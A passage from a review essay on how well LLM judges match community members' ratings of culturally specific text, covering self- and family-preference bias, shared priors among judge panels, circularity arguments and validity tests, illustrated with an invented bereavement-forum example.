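The contrast is much larger in the Igbo study. A linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored the same explanations from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.833 for language quality but below 0.115 for both factual accuracy and cultural depth. Gemini's scores were too generous on both cultural criteria. It may have lacked the knowledge to score the explanations properly. Only 26 percent of its own explanations were fully correct, although it chose the right option 97 percent of the time when the same questions were multiple choice.

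These two kappas probably exaggerate the difference. Some small models repeated themselves or produced nonsense when the prompt was in Igbo, which made bad language easy to spot. Very few explanations were culturally accurate, and kappa tends to be low when almost every text belongs in the same category. The linguist also gave each answer the same score for cultural accuracy and depth, so these are one result. A second Igbo speaker might have scored some answers differently.

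On the fourth criterion, whether an answer suited the situation, Gemini ranked the answers much as the linguist did, with a rank correlation of 0.883. But on a scale from 0 to 2, it scored them an average of 0.79 points higher than the linguist did, and it gave exactly the same score only 22 percent of the time. So Gemini would be useful for choosing between answers but not for deciding whether an answer is acceptable.

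*JuICE* provides better evidence for the pattern because the same judges look for several kinds of error in the same responses. Two native speakers and two models marked errors in each response. Each native speaker then checked the errors the other had found, and both checked the errors the models had found. The final list contains 7,470 errors from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.

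The six best judges found between 38 and 69 percent of factual errors about a culture, but only 19 to 31 percent of cases where essential cultural context was missing. They also did badly on details that were too general or had the wrong associations. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character was in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although it reminds many Indonesians of funerals and ceremonies. Missing context closely resembles omission in the African focus groups, so two studies with different methods point to the same weakness.

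A Gemini model sorted these errors into categories, which adds some uncertainty. On a sample, its agreement with people (kappa 0.56) was almost the same as people's agreement with each other (0.59). Misclassifying some errors would blur the contrast between categories but probably wouldn't create one this large.

Sahoo and colleagues suspect that judges also give too much credit for superficial changes. In one of their maths problems, Billy sells DVDs on a Tuesday. A model changed this to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali, although the festival has no particular connection with selling CDs. The human raters gave the seven models average scores between 0.75 and 2.68 out of 5 for cultural relevance. A small Mistral judge scored all seven between 3.17 and 3.35, so it barely distinguished the worst model from the best.

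### Whether someone has written the standard down

Vo and Koyejo found an exception to this pattern. When GPT-5 judged whether explanations correctly interpreted the meaning of cultural symbols, its correlation with human raters was 0.81, the highest for any criterion in *CURE*. Judges in *JuICE* often got this kind of interpretation wrong, and even the six best found only 25 to 55 percent of errors involving associations.

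The likely reason is that *CURE* supplies reference material on what each symbol means, while judges in *JuICE* had to notice errors without help. Arif and colleagues also gave their judges the relevant norm, for example that people in Indonesia don't open gifts immediately, and the judges agreed well with people. Agreement may therefore depend on whether the judge is given a written standard, not on whether the subject is a value or a detail of daily life.

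Suppose the bereavement forum's moderators give a model judge the rule that members avoid advice unless someone asks for it. The judge can check Reply A against that rule without any other information about the forum. But if members also dislike the phrase "at least he isn't suffering" and nobody has included that in the judge's instructions, the judge has to identify the problem on its own.

General instructions only partly make up for missing knowledge. *JuICE* tested Gemma-4-31B with definitions and examples of each kind of error. The share of errors on the agreed list that the model found rose from 34 to 39 percent, but the share of its reported errors that were on the list fell from 60 to 52 percent, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. When the examples covered only factual and obvious language errors, the model found fewer errors in four of the five categories that require more interpretation.

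### Results that don't fit

The Luo results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The judges had no list of Luo norms and had to assess whole stories, including pictures, yet their scores correlated more strongly with the representatives' scores than for any of the other four communities. Perhaps the good and bad Luo stories differed in obvious ways, or perhaps the judges knew more about Luo life than about AmaXhosa life. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

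Judges can also be too strict. In *The Culture Within*, people agreed with 96 percent of the judges' decisions that an answer fitted the norm, so most disagreements were over answers that judges rejected or only partly accepted and people judged more leniently. Judges may apply a written norm literally where people accept reasonable variations. That can't fully explain strict judging, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low even though they had no written norms to apply.

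Some judges are strict but still miss many errors. In *JuICE*, about 80 percent of the passages that Llama 4 Scout reported as errors were not on the agreed list of errors, and it missed more than 60 percent of the passages on that list. A few of its extra reports may have been real errors, since the researchers don't claim the list is complete. Because the direction of the bias varies this much, any correction has to use ratings from the community in question.

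### Do judges do worse where members disagree?

Disagreement among community members makes any judge look worse because it makes the members' average score a less reliable target. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is at most about the square root of the average's reliability. For the four Xichangana representatives, the average had a reliability of 0.66, so the limit is about 0.81. The best judge reached 0.51, so disagreement among the representatives explains only part of why it fell short of 1.

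Disagreement between raters explains even less of the judges' shortfall on the AmaXhosa stories. The reliability of the two representatives' average was 0.77, which limits a judge's expected correlation with it to about 0.88, but the best judge reached only 0.40. Single-rater reliability was 0.63 among both the AmaXhosa and the Luo representatives, yet the judges did far better on the Luo stories. Judges can therefore fail even where members mostly agree, although agreement between two young women doesn't show that other AmaXhosa people would agree with them.

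Radharapu and colleagues found that, on divisive questions, the more decisive judges were worse at matching the split in people's answers. Comparing judges with an average rating would not reveal this, because a judge can match the average of a divided community without matching any member's view.

### What a high agreement figure can hide

Several of the highest figures in the comparison come from raters who can't all have belonged to the communities in question. *CURE* had three annotators assess explanations from a collection in which one set of scenarios alone covers 145 countries. *The Culture Within*, which covers 75 countries, also used three annotators to check its advice. These annotators could compare an answer with a written norm, but few of them could have known from experience whether the norm was right.

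Raters who live in the right country may still be outsiders to the subgroup. Tan and colleagues defined 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, used singly or in pairs. One person belongs to at most ten of them, so three raters together could belong to at most 30. For most of the personas, the raters were judging whether the answer sounded like someone from a subgroup none of them belonged to.

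When human annotators and model judges use the same reference, they can share its mistakes. For example, a country profile might describe a custom that younger people have abandoned. An annotator and a model judge who both compare an answer with that profile will agree, with a high kappa, even if most people in the country would give different advice. Their agreement shows that the judge can apply the profile, but checking whether the profile is still accurate requires asking community members.

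A related concern is that some raters are close to the researchers. The five raters in *DIWALI* were research students who rated the problems as part of their paid research work and helped design the rating instructions. They came from different parts of India and had lived there for at least 20 years, so their views are relevant. But their scores are less independent of the researchers' ideas about good cultural adaptation than scores from parents or teachers would be. The native speakers in *JuICE* came mostly from university communities, so the errors they agreed on may be more typical of what young, educated readers notice.

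Showing people a judge's work can also make them more likely to agree with it. In *JuICE*, people checked errors that models had already found, and plausible-sounding explanations may have persuaded some of them to accept doubtful cases. The best judge found 58 percent of all the errors on the final list, but no judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found themselves. Some of this drop could be due to people noticing subtler errors rather than to persuasion.

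In Tan and colleagues' main comparison, raters chose between the answers before seeing the judge's verdict and reasoning, so neither could influence their choice. The raters then scored their agreement with the judge at 3.45 out of 5 for persona, 3.86 for values and 3.76 overall. These scores would be poor evidence on their own, because a rater can find an argument reasonable without having reached the same conclusion independently.

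Agreement scores from small samples are less precise than two decimal places suggest. The 105 labels in *The Culture Within* cover only 65 different answers, because all three annotators labelled 20 of them. Even if every label were independent, a kappa of 0.72 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.85.

A judge compared with a majority verdict has an advantage over members compared with one another, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's. In the CuBEs study, the best judge agreed with the majority label much more closely than people in the same country agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that the judge understood the countries better than their residents did. Suppose each forum member independently gives the forum's usual verdict on 70 percent of replies. Two members will agree with each other 58 percent of the time, but a judge exactly as good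 as one member will agree with the majority of five members about 63 percent of the time.

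## Is a judge circular when it shares the generator's assumptions?

Comparing a judge with community members tests it against something outside the models. In many evaluations, one model writes the text, another scores it, and nobody from the community reads it. If both models learned how to console people from the same self-help articles, a high score for Reply A, with its journal and counsellor, may only reflect what they both learned from those articles.

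Critics of such judging make three separate charges:

- **Self-preference:** the judge gives its own text higher marks than it deserves.
- **Family preference:** the judge favours text from related models, such as other versions from the same developer.
- **Shared prior:** the judge and the generator have the same mistaken picture of the community.

If GPT-5 wrote Reply A, the bereavement forum's moderators can avoid self-preference and family preference by choosing a judge from another model family, such as Claude. But this won't remove any prior the two models share, and Claude may have learned the same advice-heavy idea of consolation.

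### Judges that favour their own text

A model that ranks its own answers first isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be the best. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and counted how often each judge wrongly passed it:

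ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own text ÷ rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' text.

A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On coding problems, most of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem. Its verdicts were 97 percent accurate overall, so it probably passed very little of the other models' faulty code. On an instruction-following test, only two judges had ratios significantly above 1.

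The researchers also used a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, such as tone. Self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. No program can check tone, so the reference was the majority verdict of five large models. If most of those models shared a mistake, it counted as the correct answer. This part of the study can therefore detect favouritism but not assumptions that the models share.

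Some models favour other models' answers over their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between their own answers and others of about equal quality, with each pair shown in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74 percent of the time. Its baseline, which is how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when comparing two other models' answers, was 43 percent. The difference of 31 percentage points was the largest in the study. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 23 points less often than its baseline.

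Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equal in quality. On deliberately difficult cases, their decisions matched human groupings 80 percent of the time. But if they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem biased against itself even when it judged those answers correctly. The figures for individual models are therefore less certain than the finding that models differ. Among the more biased models, bias fell by about a third on average when the judge chose the better answer on each of five qualities before giving a verdict.

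### Judges that favour related models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favor answers from their own model family, using four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each judge compared pairs of answers from the four families, and no judge saw its own text. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the related judge than from the other three. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma.

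Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers. Yi's answers received 49.7 percent of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the other judges, so the Yi judge did favour them. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, but mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

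Controlling for two people's shared verdicts on the answers didn't reduce the family effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. On average, judges assigned tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability of tokens in other text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good text might also be more predictable to a judge. If familiarity is the cause, judges could also undervalue text that no model would have written, such as a forum member's abrupt but kind reply.

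The models date from 2024 and were unreliable judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55 percent of pairs. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which may have hidden some of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Even so, panels with a judge related to one of the writers reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons.

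### The argument that such judging is circular by construction

Self-preference and family preference are biases that researchers can measure and reduce. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that when one model evaluates another, the justification is "circular by construction". This objection would apply even to a judge with neither bias.

They say a claim has support, which they call warrant, if accepted rules of inference connect it to observations. A further step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, validated rule. "Semantic laundering" happens when a weakly supported claim looks well supported after passing through a trusted channel, even though no step has added warrant.

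On the bereavement forum, Reply A is in effect the generator's proposal for what suits the members. A judge model gives the reply 6 out of 7, and the moderators record the score as evidence. The proposal now looks better supported, but nobody has learned anything new about what members think, because the score is another model's output and not an observation of the forum.

Romanchuk and Bondar derive this circularity from three assumptions about a system: it treats the outputs of models and tools as interchangeable, takes whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets those outputs affect which claims it accepts. A claim from one model can then count as justified because of another claim of the same kind. They add that a more capable judge wouldn't help, which is right about justification but not about accuracy. A better judge might score every reply exactly as members would, but without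 evidence from members, the moderators would have no good reason to believe that it did.

Judging is arguably circular only when nothing from outside the models checks the judge. Members' ratings are new observations, so they add support even by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition. If the judge's scores closely match members' scores on 200 replies, moderators can rely on that record as well as on the model's output when the judge scores a similar new reply. Romanchuk and Bondar might object that a tested judge still isn't a validated rule, since their examples of such rules are mathematical derivations and verified algorithms. That standard seems too strict, because people reasonably rely on many instruments with known error rates but no proof of correctness.

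Romanchuk and Bondar limit the theorem to systems that meet their assumptions, and state that a system can prevent laundering by not counting generated text as observation. A forum does roughly that when it treats the judge's scores as predictions of members' ratings and checks some of those predictions.

A judge and a generator that share training can still make different mistakes. In the Igbo study, Gemini was far better at choosing correct answers about customs and proverbs than at explaining them, so a model may recognise an error that it would make when writing. The judge may also have information that the generator lacked, such as the forum's written rules. How circular the judge is therefore depends on how much of its score comes from the community rather than from assumptions it shares with the generator.

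### How a shared prior limits a panel of judges

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts. The community signal is what members actually think of the text, the shared prior is the error about members' views that all the models share, and noise is specific to each judge. Say the score has a total variance of 1, with 0.1 from the signal, 0.5 from the shared prior and 0.4 from noise.

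Two judges have the signal and the prior in common, so their scores correlate at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Each judge's correlation with the signal is only √0.1, or 0.32. Averaging k judges reduces the noise but leaves the prior untouched:

correlation with the signal = √(0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ k)).

However many judges the panel has, this can't exceed √(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.41.

The table compares the judges with members whose scores are half signal and half individual variation. The scores of two such members correlate at 0.5, so the members agree with each other less than the judges do.

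| Number of scores averaged | Judges' correlation with the signal | Members' correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.41 | 1.00 |

A single community member is a better guide to the community's values than any number of judges. Yet the scores from two separate panels of ten judges would correlate at 0.94, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for strong evidence that the scores are right.

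Mixing model families helps if part of the prior is specific to each family. If half of it were, averaging across many families would raise the limit to √(0.1 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.53, but the part that all the families share would remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

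9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

The same kind of discount applies to members who have discussed a text. Adding more judges of this sort would provide at most 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one item if they had been independent.

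Some of these mistakes were probably readings that a large minority of the 100 people shared. The task also has little to do with a community's values. It does show that judges from different companies can make the same errors, but only a study of cultural judgements can show whether this happens with them too.

### Agreement among 42 judges

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges agree because they recognise good answers or because they have the same blind spots. They used 42 judges: 15 existing models and 27 versions they had trained or given extra examples.

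The judges scored chatbot answers from two Indian benchmarks: Samiksha, which covers health, and Pariksha, which covers health, finance and everyday life. Three people independently rated each of Pariksha's 1,182 items, which are in eight languages. Five of the existing models judged Pariksha, and 14 judged Samiksha.

Pariksha has three criteria, the first of which is task quality, or whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check. The researchers treat the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented information), as subjective. Raters agreed about hallucinations no better than they did about language, though it is a little surprising to treat hallucinations as subjective, since people can look up facts.

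A judge can match an average or a majority verdict more easily than one person can match another person's scores. On task quality, comparing the judges with the average of three people would have raised their correlation with people from 0.418 to 0.519. The judges would then have appeared to outperform the people, whose correlation with one another was 0.474.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore averaged two people's scores and compared both the judge's scores and a third person's with that average. The third person's distance from the average is the human floor, which a judge should reach. They express distance as the angle whose cosine is the correlation, so 0° is perfect agreement and 90° is none.

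| Criterion | Judge with judge | Judge with person | Person with person | Judges' angle | Human floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 75.4° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 73.1° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 60.7° | 56.4° |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with one another (0.356) as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 percent as high. A researcher who saw only the agreement among judges might conclude that the judges were as good as human raters.

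The judges did much better on task quality. They agreed with people 88 percent as much as people agreed with one another, and the best judge was slightly closer to the human average than the held-out person was. The same models judged the same answers on every criterion, so their weaker results on the subjective criteria don't mean they are bad judges in general. But task quality was the only checkable criterion, so the results are weak evidence for a general rule about checkable criteria.

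Agreement was much lower on Samiksha. Judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.180 and with people's at 0.093. When judges chose between two answers, their kappa was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. The researchers' examples suggest that judges and people disagreed partly because the judges rewarded medically complete answers, while people also cared about whether patients could afford the treatment and whether the answer reassured them.

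However, Samiksha's published ratings don't identify the human raters, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed with each other or how much their disagreement lowered the judges' correlation with them.

The judges also used a narrower range of scores than people did. That doesn't explain the disagreement, since adjusting the judges' scores on Pariksha to match the distribution of people's scores changed the angles by at most 0.13°. The gap seemed to vary by language, from large in Bengali to almost none in Telugu, although some of the samples were small.

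### Why changing the model family didn't help

Judges' preference for their own model family doesn't explain the Samiksha results. Three models wrote the answers, and two of them came from the same families as some of the judges. After controlling for answer quality, Mukherjee and colleagues found that related judges' scores for each family's answers differed from other judges' scores by at most 0.035 standard deviations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the findings of Awuni and colleagues, who tested different models and had them choose between answers instead of scoring each one.

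The judges with the most similar scores on Samiksha came from different companies. The three closest pairs were Qwen3-Next and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2, and Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large 3. A pair of Qwen models came fourth. This is good evidence that avoiding related judges doesn't remove what judges have in common. It doesn't show whether the similarity comes from training data, training methods or something else.

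Averaging more judges helped up to a point. On task quality, the average of two judges was closer to the human reference than the held-out person was. On the subjective criteria, the average of all five judges still fell short of the human floor, at 67.6° for linguistic acceptability and 65.5° for hallucinations.

Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited panel would stay outside the floor, at 66.5° and 64.6°. That estimate is fragile because it assumes that the gain from each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, whereas the gains from averaging usually shrink more slowly. The variance example offers another way to estimate the limit. If the signal is the view that human raters have in common, then an unlimited panel's correlation with it is

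judge with person ÷ √(judge with judge × person with person).

For linguistic acceptability, this correlation is 0.207 ÷ √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.58, while one person's is √0.357, or 0.60. For hallucinations, the panel reaches 0.67 and one person 0.60. A very large panel might match or beat one human rater, but it would still fall well short of the people's common view, which the average of more and more people would approach.

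By the same reasoning, the signal accounts for about 12 percent of a judge's variance on linguistic acceptability, the shared part for 24 percent, twice as much, and noise for 64 percent. These judges are noisier than those in the invented example but have a less dominant prior.

Training changed how the judges used the scale more than what they rewarded. The researchers trained three open models on people's ratings of other Samiksha questions. Before training, the models' scores were about a third as spread out as people's; afterwards, they were slightly more spread out than people's, but the angle stayed at about 87° to 88°. The correlation between the models' scores and people's rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, and the models' judgements of completeness got worse.

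When the researchers gave a trained model, Sarvam-M, examples that people had scored, its correlation rose to 0.18, compared with 0.12 for the much larger GPT-5.5. Rescaling a trained model's scores didn't achieve the same gain, so the examples probably conveyed something about the raters' preferences. The researchers tried adding examples with only one model.

### One judge and two groups of people

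Agreement with people also depends on which people researchers ask. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, compared six model judges with five American and five mainland Chinese raters. Instead of text, they used 626 pictures of food, clothes and buildings, half American and half Chinese. Some showed convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with poor quality and people in mainland China with fresh, reliable meals.

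Raters within each group agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.12, partly because the researchers chose many scenes that would divide them. Both groups recognised which culture a scene came from, so they disagreed only about its merits.

On the five-point scale, the judges' ratings of Chinese scenes differed from the Chinese raters' by an average of 0.94 points and from the American raters' by 1.83. For American scenes, the average differences were 1.10 from the Chinese raters and 0.87 from the Americans. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the judges rarely used the two lowest ratings, and the Chinese raters gave higher ratings than the Americans on most of the disputed scenes. A judge that avoids low ratings will therefore be closer to the Chinese raters even if it has no information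 about Chinese taste.

The judges' use of the rating scale didn't fully explain their lean. When the researchers told them to answer as Americans, they used the low ratings somewhat more, but five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese raters' view of Chinese scenes. Three judges came from American companies and three from Chinese ones, and both groups leaned the same way on those scenes. The developer's country changed the lean by only about 0.1 points, so choosing a judge by its developer's country would have made little difference.

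Examples with human ratings didn't correct the lean either, and moved the judges slightly further from the American raters even when those ratings came from Americans. This differs from the result for Sarvam-M, perhaps because the tasks and models were different. Scored examples therefore won't necessarily help a forum's judge.

The study had only ten raters, all familiar with both cultures, and a model generated all the main pictures. A smaller test with real photographs showed the same pattern, but weaker. Still, the recommendation to report agreement with each group separately applies equally to text, because a judge can match a combined average without matching either group.

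### Rubrics that models write

A model's assumptions can also enter an evaluation before judging begins. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a model reads a request, writes its own criteria for a good answer, and scores answers against them. On the bereavement forum, such a model might require a good reply to the widow to validate her feelings, suggest ways to cope and mention professional help. Reply A would score well on these criteria and Reply B badly, and the judge's explanation would look careful because it covered every criterion.

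*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from models and human experts on 1,147 pairs of answers. Judges were 27 percentage points less accurate at choosing the better answer with a rubric they had written themselves than with one from the experts. The models were good at listing requirements that the request stated but often missed implied ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

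The researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary answers. Their experts also worked only from the request and didn't represent any community. The result is still a warning for communities with unwritten norms, because a model can't tell from the widow's post that the forum dislikes unrequested advice.

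*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests checking whether a judge's verdicts can be predicted from the rubric's text alone. The researchers' predictions were better than chance. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some requirements are easier to meet than others, and a predictor can learn which ones. But if moderators could predict nearly all of a judge's verdicts this way, the scores would reveal little about the replies.

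### Test cases and training data from models

Test posts written by a model can favour that model. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write passages for translation, then score all three models' translations. On average across four languages, every model ranked itself first.

Writing the test and scoring it both contributed to a model's advantage on its own test. When the models wrote the passages but an independent program scored the translations, Claude ranked 0.09 places higher (out of three) on its own test than on the others' tests. When Claude also did the scoring, its advantage was 0.55 places. GPT-4.1's advantage grew less, from 0.24 to 0.29.

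The researchers trace the problem partly to repetitive writing. Models wrote with little variety in languages they knew poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara, and each was better at translating passages that resembled its own writing. Filtering the passages for variety reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. *Silencer* (2025) also finds that tests can favour the models that wrote them, and attributes this to several causes that need separate remedies.

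Something similar could happen with a small community. A model trained on little text from bereavement forums might generate twenty posts that all end by asking for advice, because it produces that kind of post most readily. Reply A's style would suit them. None would resemble the widow's post, which doesn't ask for anything, so even an excellent judge couldn't show how the generator responds to such posts. Using real posts, with their writers' permission, would avoid this.

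A judge can also share the generator's assumptions through training data, which is less visible. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself, a model descended from it or another model in its family. Suppose the forum trains a small open model on 5,000 replies written by GPT-5, then asks GPT-5 to judge the result. The generator and the judge have different names and come from different developers, but the generator learned to write like the judge. To detect this, readers need to know who or what wrote the generator's training data, as well as the posts, the rubric and any reference labels.

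## What tests show that a score is valid, and how can member ratings correct model scores?

Even a judge that shares nothing with the generator may measure the wrong thing. Suppose the bereavement forum's moderators plan to publish every reply that a judge scores at 50 or more. They first need evidence that the scores are good enough for that purpose.

### Validity as an argument

Specialists in psychological and educational testing faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. On this view, a score is valid for a particular use, not in general. Michael Kane, another testing specialist, turned the idea into a procedure: write down every step between the score and the decision, then look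 for evidence for each one, especially the doubtful ones. The moderators' plan has four steps:

1. The judge applies the forum's rubric correctly to the reply.
2. It would give a similar score on another run or with another wording of the prompt.
3. Members would give the reply a similar score.
4. Publishing replies that score at least 50 does more good than harm.

Running the judge 50 times provides evidence only about the second step. The fourth step can fail even if the others hold, for example if newly bereaved people stop posting once they learn that machines answer them.

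Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach adapted these ideas for computer science. Chehbouni and colleagues list the seven kinds of validity in Jacobs and Wallach's framework. The forum's moderators could check them as follows.

| Kind of validity | What moderators could check |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether the scores look plausible to members |
| Content | Whether the rubric covers everything members care about, including invented experience |
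| Convergent | Whether the scores rise and fall with members' ratings |
| Discriminant | Whether the scores also reflect something irrelevant, such as polish |
| Predictive | Whether the scores predict which replies members later accept |
| Hypothesis | Whether the scores fit what people already know, such as that members understand the forum better than strangers do |
| Consequential | What happens to the forum when moderators rely on the scores |

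Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges too quickly, assuming that the judges can stand in for people, evaluate competently, handle large volumes and save money. Early studies mostly defended the first assumption by showing that judges' scores correlated with human ratings, as evidence of convergent validity. But this correlation means little if the human ratings are poor or measure something else.

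The main example is SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries. Its human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later studies had model judges score the summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. One prompt described the lowest mark as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. When human raters and model judges are given such different tasks, it is hard to know what a correlation between their scores measures.

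Chehbouni and colleagues' criticism doesn't prove that model judges are invalid. They reviewed commonly cited papers, not a representative sample, and better human ratings would address much of their criticism. A forum can start by giving members and the model judge the same question and scale, then run tests that don't rely on agreement alone.

### Real replies, random replies and imitations

A very easy test is whether a judge can tell a reply to the widow from a reply to somebody else. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *RECOM*, using questions from AskReddit, a large Reddit forum for open-ended questions. Five small models answered 11,528 questions, and the researchers compared each answer with the forum's own replies. They then repeated the comparison after pairing every question with an answer to a different question.

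A high score can be misleading. BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares the meanings of words in two texts, scored the real answers at 85 to 87 percent and the mismatched answers at about 84 percent.

Three model judges separated real answers from mismatched ones much better. On 1,000 of the questions, they rated how faithfully an answer reflected the views in the forum's discussion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.85 to 3.20 for real answers and from 1.11 to 1.18 for mismatched ones. These gaps are at least two standard deviations wide, but even a judge that knows nothing about the forum could easily tell that an answer about favourite films doesn't reflect a discussion of bad bosses.

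The judges also agreed well with one another on faithfulness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. But half of the answers in that calculation were mismatched, so some of the agreement only shows that all three judges noticed answers to the wrong question. The alpha for the real answers alone would be more informative. Krishnappa and colleagues had not yet compared the judges' scores with human ratings.

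A harder test compares members' replies with outsiders' imitations. The moderators could choose 60 old posts, each with a reply that members endorse. Outsiders would read the forum's rules and a few threads, then write a reply of similar length to each post. If the judge scores the member's reply higher in 45 of the 60 pairs, its success rate is 75 percent, with a standard error of about 6 points, which is clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

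Imitations are a particular risk with language models. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson studied four models and 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When a model was prompted to speak as a member of a group, its answers were more likely to reflect what outsiders think of the group than what members think of themselves. One reason is that models learn from text that names a group, whether members or outsiders wrote it.

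A judge that plays a forum member might therefore rate an outsider's idea of grief as more convincing than a real member's words. This is only a hypothesis, because the study tested models as substitutes for people, not as judges. The imitation test would check it, but a judge might pass by recognising only the members' vocabulary, not the forum's values.

### Changing values and style separately

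The moderators can edit replies to find out which of these a judge responds to. Suppose a member wrote Reply B, so the brother was real. Adding "Put Tom's cup away tonight, it helped me" keeps the forum's plain style but breaks its norm against unrequested advice. Rewriting the original in formal English changes the style but not the values. The table shows invented average scores for 40 replies edited in these ways.

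| Version | Members' score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Forum style, no advice | 80 | 85 |
| Forum style, unrequested advice | 40 | 75 |
| Formal style, no advice | 70 | 60 |
| Formal style, unrequested advice | 30 | 50 |

The judge's scores fall when someone adds advice to a reply, so it passes the simplest version of the test. But advice lowers the judge's score by only 10 points and members' ratings by 40, while formal language lowers the judge's score by 25 points and members' ratings by 10. The judge therefore scores a reply that gives advice in the forum's style above one that listens but sounds formal, while members rate the listening reply higher.

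Edits can accidentally change more than one thing. Making a reply more formal might also make it sound colder, and members could reasonably dislike the coldness rather than the formal style. Members should read the edited replies before the test and discard any that also differ from the original in another important way.

### Length and fluency

Differences in answer length can look like differences in quality. In *RECOM*, one version of BERTScore seemed to rank the five models well, with gaps of up to 0.63 standard deviations between them. But the models' average answer length ranged from 12 to 33 words, and the ranking nearly matched their order from shortest to longest. After Krishnappa and colleagues statistically removed the effect of length, the largest gap fell to 0.09 standard deviations. One of the three model judges also gave slightly higher relevance scores to longer answers (a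 correlation of about 0.19).

A valid score can still depend on length, though. The bereavement forum values short replies, so a good judge should mark some long ones down. A better check is whether the gap between the judge's scores and members' scores changes with length. If the judge scores 30-word replies 5 points higher than members do, and 150-word replies 25 points higher, its scores favor long replies more than members' scores do. The same comparison works for fluency.

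### Predicting what members will accept

The moderators could also have the judge score 300 new replies and hide the scores. Volunteers who have been on the forum for years could then read all 300 in private and vote on which to publish, and the moderators could compare their votes with the scores. If the moderators published only the high-scoring replies, they would never learn whether members would have liked the others. The private vote tests those too, without sending bad replies to grieving people.

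If the judge gives each reply a probability of acceptance, members should accept about 80 percent of the replies it rates at 80 percent. A judge can rank replies well and still fail this check. Members should also vote before anyone sees the judge's scores, because they might defer to those scores.

### Could the judge replace a member?

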